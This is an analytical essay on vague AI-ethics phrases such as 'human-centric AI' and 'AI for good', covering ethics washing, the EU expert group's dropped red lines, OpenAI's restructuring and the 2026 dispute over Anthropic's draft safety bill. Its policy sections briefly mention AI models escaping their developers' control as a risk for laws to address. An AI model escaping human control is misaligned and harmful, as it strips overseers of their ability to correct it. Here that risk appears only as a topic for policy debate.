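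Holding a company to account is different from guiding its staff. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that before a company releases a product, its internal auditors ask how the product might fail to meet the company's own published principles. The auditors still have to decide what "fair" means for that product, but once they write down their answer, other people can dispute it more easily than they could a slogan.

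### Words that people have good reason to argue about

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as democracy and art, are "essentially contested". People who fully understand the word still disagree about what deserves it, and no dictionary could settle the matter. Arguing over such a word can still be worthwhile, as when campaigners made a serious point by denying that a country without votes for women was a democracy.

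Gallie thought that such a dispute needs an original example whose authority all sides accept, or they may be talking about different things. Human rights lawyers can point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), and followers of Mike Cooley can point to the lathe that the turner still controlled. It is hard to think of an AI system that everyone who promises to benefit humanity would accept as a model. Mittelstadt, who applies Gallie's idea to AI, also warns that people who share a word may not notice that they disagree until someone has to put the word into practice.

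*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) reports on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. Participants interpreted "public good" in different ways but shared some central ideas: fairness, a sense of community, and services that let people live meaningful lives. They accepted that AI matters to the British economy, but considered growth only one part of the public good. They also doubted that the public good would come from any programme that treats social problems as a job for AI.

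The institute's researchers then drew up four expectations and developed them with the participants. AI should be fair and centred on people, address the needs of communities, serve future generations, and be used "only where necessary and effective". The last condition rules out many uses. For example, a council that could reach lonely residents through volunteers would have to explain why a chatbot was necessary.

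Forty-seven people cannot represent Britain, and expectations such as fairness are as broad as anything in a principles document. The participants also wanted AI to benefit everyone and protect the most vulnerable, which may be impossible when a council has to choose between two clients. But their idea of the public good was clear enough to conflict with some government policy.

### Agreeing on what to do but not why

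The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended another kind of vagueness, the "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on the reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI policy and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a successful example. Governments with different religions and ideologies accepted a list of rights without settling where rights come from.

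Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a problem is urgent and the deeper dispute shows no sign of ending. They think, for example, that people worried about present harms and people worried about much more advanced AI could support the same policies against AI-generated disinformation.

This defence works well for many rules but poorly for the four phrases. A client's daughter, a trade union and a privacy lawyer could all support a ban on hidden cameras in clients' flats for different reasons, and an inspector could enforce it. Governments tend to agree on the phrase "human-centric AI" but disagree about what to do.

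Stix, who had coordinated the EU's expert group on AI, and Maas recognise this danger. They call an agreement that never gets beyond broad principles "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it makes people less able to discuss their differences openly without producing any policy. The New Delhi declaration, which India and the United States described so differently, came close to this.

### Open terms in law

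Lawyers work with vague terms all the time. In many countries drivers must take "reasonable care", and a court decides what that means on an icy road. Later drivers and their insurers can rely on the decision. When governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950, its guarantee of respect for "private life" was hardly more precise than "human-centred AI" is now. Seventy years later, Dutch judges could draw on decades of case law about private life when they ruled against SyRI.

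Open wording can even be an advantage. A ban on video cameras in bathrooms would not cover a sensor that reconstructs the same scene from radio waves, but a right to private life could.

Technical standards can also make a term more precise. The EU has asked European standards bodies to spell out the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

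But this takes time, as the SyRI case showed. It also works only if someone has the authority to interpret the term and someone else has the right to ask for an interpretation. A phrase that appears only in a national strategy or on a company's website usually meets neither condition, so its writers can leave it vague indefinitely.

### The phrase most exposed to the objection

The objection applies least to human rights by design, because treaties list the rights and courts interpret them, although engineers still have a lot of freedom over the "by design" part. In most strategies, human-centred AI is as vague as its critics claim, but the ISO standard and Article 14 of the AI Act have given parts of it a definite meaning. Moore has good reason to complain that people who speak of AI for good seldom define "good". But a project with that label must at least name a problem, and a trial such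 as the one on HIV prevention can show whether the problem has shrunk.

The objection applies most strongly to beneficial AI. No treaty, standard or list of problems determines what the phrase covers, and the intended beneficiaries can range from a company's customers to all future generations. The plan to replace Ada and Ben's home visits with fall detectors counts as beneficial if the council adds up the points, but not if the council protects a minimum for each client. A company can also promise that its AI will benefit humanity in the long run, which nobody alive today will be able to disprove.

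London and Heidari have shown that "beneficial" can have a precise meaning, but a company that merely promises beneficial AI has not committed to their definition or any other. Outsiders could check the promise only if the company stated who should benefit, by how much and by when.

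## The objection that the phrases serve the AI industry

Critics make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that AI companies use phrases such as "human-centric" and "AI for good" to gain publicity, to delay binding rules, and to influence the rules that are adopted. Such promises may be worth a lot to a company even if nobody can check them.

| Companies use the phrases… | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
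|---|---|---|
| **as publicity** | A company advertises its values but makes the same products and decisions as before | It gives up something valuable because of them |
| **to put off binding rules** | Officials delay or drop a law because voluntary principles exist or are on the way | Laws come just as soon, or build on the principles |
| **to shape the rules** | A text changes in companies' favour while they help to write it | Companies take part, and the result still costs them a lot |

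Such behaviour is usually called "ethics washing", but writers disagree about what the term covers. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in their research review *Digital ethicswashing*, use it to mean misleading communication that makes AI look ethical without any substance behind it. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), in slides for a panel at the European Parliament, defined it as organising ethical debates in order to postpone, avoid or replace regulation. A company can do one without the other. For example, its engineers may sincerely follow its principles while its lobbyists tell ministers that the principles make a law unnecessary.

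Publicity may also do less harm than critics fear. James Steinhoff, who studies the AI industry at University College Dublin, cites research suggesting that publicity has little effect because audiences are not so easily fooled.

### The red lines of the EU expert group

Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. His slides list 52 members, of whom 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives because they include lobby associations. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counts 26 from business, but only six from civil society, among the 56 people who were members over the group's lifetime. The official figure of ten for civil society probably included business associations.

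The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, AI that hides the fact that it is AI, and research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger says that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, then told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. Neither "non-negotiable" nor "red lines" appears in the final text.

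Other members support parts of this account. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that industry members played down the risks of AI and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group DigitalEurope, worked to get the term "red lines" removed. Thiébault Weber, who represented European trade unions, called the process undemocratic. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta on Pachl's account, but EUobserver quotes her calling the group "very diverse". The companies did not win every argument; the other members refused when Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the EU text.

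Academics as well as industry members threatened to leave. Metzinger also wanted a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over it, and the section shrank to a footnote. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford had funding from Google and Microsoft, though he says his funders had no influence on his work. It is hard to see what either company stood to gain from the cut, and some of Metzinger's disappointment was with colleagues who simply thought he was wrong.

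The case is good evidence that companies shaped a text, although the account of the ultimatum comes mainly from Metzinger. But the text was not binding, and most of the red lines later returned in some form. The AI Act bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It does not cover military systems, so the red line on autonomous weapons is still missing.

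There is some evidence of delay too. The group was also supposed to recommend laws, but it broke off that discussion in November 2018 because the ethics guidelines were running late. The interruption lasted only months, and nobody has shown that companies planned it. The European Commission shares the responsibility because it chose the members. Internal documents obtained by EUobserver show that officials originally planned to include more people from civil society and fewer from companies.

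In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject.

### Industry money in universities

Rodrigo Ochigame made a broader accusation in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). After 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, Ochigame concluded that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" in universities to avoid legal restrictions.

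A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban it. Ochigame argued that companies accept the first two but oppose bans, and that talk of "ethical AI" suits this position. In 2019, for example, several American cities banned facial recognition by public bodies, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. A large company may even prefer a mild law to no law, since it can afford the specialists needed to comply.

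Some of the evidence concerns money and jobs. A former Google policy executive was the first director of a $27 million fund run from MIT and Harvard, and a former Google vice president was one of the two heads of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Links like these show that companies had opportunities to influence research, but not that they used them.

Ochigame is more specific about the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of software to help decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues thought courts should not use such software at all. The draft instead listed requirements for using it responsibly, such as better data and training. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try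 to say". After criticism, the staff added that many experts thought the software's score alone could never justify detention.

Here an industry-led body preferred adjustments over a ban, as Ochigame's theory predicts. But Ochigame points out that none of the Partnership's major companies sold this kind of software, so they had little money at stake. Perhaps they feared a precedent for products they did sell, or perhaps the staff honestly believed that better software would be fairer than judges. Ito's group had produced the research against the software, so its institution's ties to the industry had not stopped its researchers from criticising the software.

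Company funding can influence a field without changing anyone's mind. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto quoted by EUobserver, thinks academics who are critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund. Officials looking for an expert will then hear one view more often than its merits deserve, even if everyone in the field is sincere. Rainer Mühlhoff's *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* adds that commissioned guidelines can narrow the question. Researchers who help a company make its system fairer may never ask whether society should want the system.

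Researchers could test Abdalla's idea by comparing the conclusions of academics with and without industry funding, taking into account what the funded academics believed before they received it. Ochigame's article is one insider's testimony, so it cannot establish how common the problem was.

### The speech at the AI for Good summit

In July 2025 Abeba Birhane, who had long objected to the label "AI for good", was due to give a keynote speech at the ITU's summit of that name in Geneva. She had submitted her summary a month earlier and her slides a week earlier. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, recalls that two hours before the speech, the organisers told her to change it substantially or turn it into an informal interview without slides.

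She went through the slides with them. They had her remove references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and change "genocide" to "war crimes". She also took out a slide about Meta and illegal downloading. The last dispute was over a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco.

In *AI for good, with caveats*, Goudarzi (2025) reports Birhane as saying that the organisers would also have accepted the slide if she had added hundreds of other logos, so that it did not single out those five. When Birhane refused, they told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later. She gave the speech with the logos on the screen.

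According to Coda Story, the ITU replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints", but did not deny asking for cuts. Birhane said that nobody from the ITU had contacted her or apologised.

The organisers may have had more than one motive. A UN agency has member states on both sides of the war in Gaza, which could explain the cuts about Israel and Palestine but explains the demand about the logos less well. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have both sponsored the summit, and by Birhane's count 37 of the 82 speakers on the main stage came from industry, compared with five from universities and three from civil society. No evidence has emerged that any company asked for the changes, but organisers who depend on sponsors may make such changes without being asked.

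The dispute supports the claim about publicity. Companies gain from appearing at an event about doing good, and the organisers tried to keep criticism of particular companies off its stage. The dispute does not directly show whether the phrase delays or shapes laws.

### Does OpenAI's mission bind OpenAI?

OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity allows a stricter test, because the company's legal structure has changed while the mission has stayed much the same. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits, with the first investors limited to 100 times what they had put in.

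In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The new company would have controlled the business, leaving the non-profit with shares and charitable work. Former employees and others objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

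OpenAI completed the restructuring that October and removed the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general also obtained safety conditions. When directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, and a safety committee can stop the release of a model.

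The mission did not prevent OpenAI from giving investors a share of unlimited profits, but it was more than publicity, because American charities must use their assets for their stated purpose and attorneys general can enforce this. They would have had much weaker legal grounds to act if an ordinary company had put the same mission on its website.

OpenAI's mission still mostly governs who controls the company and how its directors make decisions. Nobody has defined what would count as benefiting humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. A Kenyan data worker who thinks OpenAI has made her life worse cannot bring that case, although the mission is meant to benefit her too.

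### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, accepts that companies use ethical language to resist regulation, but thinks some critics are wrong to treat ethics as nothing more than company boards and voluntary codes (*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, 2020). Moral philosophy is a way of examining a practice, and people can use it to ask whether an industry should regulate itself at all.

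The critics themselves rely on moral inquiry. Metzinger's case for red lines was an ethical argument, and so is Birhane's question about whom "AI for good" is good for. But Bietti's defence of moral inquiry does not extend to slogans, or to companies that publish principles and ignore them.

Another reply is that the EU's voluntary guidelines led to binding law. The Commission used five of the expert group's seven principles in the AI Act it proposed in 2021, two years after the guidelines. One of them, human oversight, became a legal duty. The Commission left out social and environmental well-being, which it considered too vague for a law.

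This counts against the idea that voluntary principles always replace regulation. The principles may still have delayed it, since nobody knows when the EU would have acted without them. The clearest delay came later, when the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to reduce the burden on business. Companies that want to delay a law may therefore have more success arguing about competitiveness than about ethics.

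### When companies ask for laws

Several company leaders now say they want binding rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. This counts against the view that companies talk about benefiting humanity only to avoid regulation.

The most detailed proposal came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and measures to slow the most advanced development. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model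 to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that only large companies can afford. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had already suggested relying on product liability instead of government approval. Liability law gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm their products cause, but it works poorly for a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it.

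People who don't oppose regulation also worry about capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the company should have much say over the pace.

Safety advocates had a different complaint. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and finds Anthropic's version much weaker. Outsiders could also compare the draft with the policy framework Anthropic had published in June, which included *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

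| | Framework, June | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocking a dangerous model** | The government should be able to block or deter its use | The Commerce Department must persuade a court that severe harm is imminent | The government could block training or release |
| **Evaluators** | Government and industry set standards for them | They certify themselves | Audits are mandatory, and some evaluators work inside companies |
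| **State laws** | Congress may override them only if it passes rigorous federal rules | Federal law overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft defines severe harm as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

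Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language. He said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim acknowledges that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

There is also a respectable reason to involve a court, since an administration could punish a company it dislikes by blocking its models. Hashim thinks the government's treatment of Anthropic explains much of the draft. But that risk does not justify letting evaluators certify themselves. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a licence would give a regulator some way to stop that.

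### Telling self-interest from public interest

If voluntary principles count as ethics washing and support for binding rules counts as regulatory capture, a company cannot clear itself whatever it does, and the accusation is no help in deciding what it should do. Critics need to say what a company acting in the public interest would do differently.

The fact that a company gains from an argument does not show that the argument is wrong. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Sacks's position is open to the same objection, since lighter rules would suit many technology investors.

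A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. A law can avoid this by exempting smaller developers, but the exemption has to last. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Sacks argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Falling computing prices give his argument some support. If training at that threshold costs $16 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, it will cost $2 million in six years. Anthropic's June framework contains a possible remedy, an annual review of which developers the rules should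 cover.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to call self-serving. If a rival is 100 days behind Anthropic and both have to wait 75 days, the rival is still 100 days behind. Both would lose ground to any foreign company that did not have to wait. A permanent limit on capability, by contrast, could protect whichever companies reached it first.

A company's private lobbying should also match its public statements. By this standard, the leaked draft is evidence against Anthropic, because it was weaker than the June framework on evaluators and on blocking models. Amodei's November essay is evidence in its favour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally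 want the opposite on both points. But an essay requires little of the company, and this one appeared after the draft was criticised.

Actions a company takes before any law requires them are better evidence. Anthropic says it has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. Outsiders can judge how much this means by whether the evaluators may publish criticism and whether the company ever delays a profitable model because of the evaluators' findings.

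Whether a rule is good doesn't depend on the motives of the company proposing it, so Congress could judge the proposal on its merits. Motives matter most where legislators have to trust the company, such as when only the company knows what its models can do, or when the wording leaves it room to decide what "safe" means. Licensed evaluators and a regulator with its own technical staff would reduce the need for that trust. If Anthropic's next draft for Congress includes both, that will be stronger evidence of the company's intentions than anything its chief executive has written about benefiting humanity.
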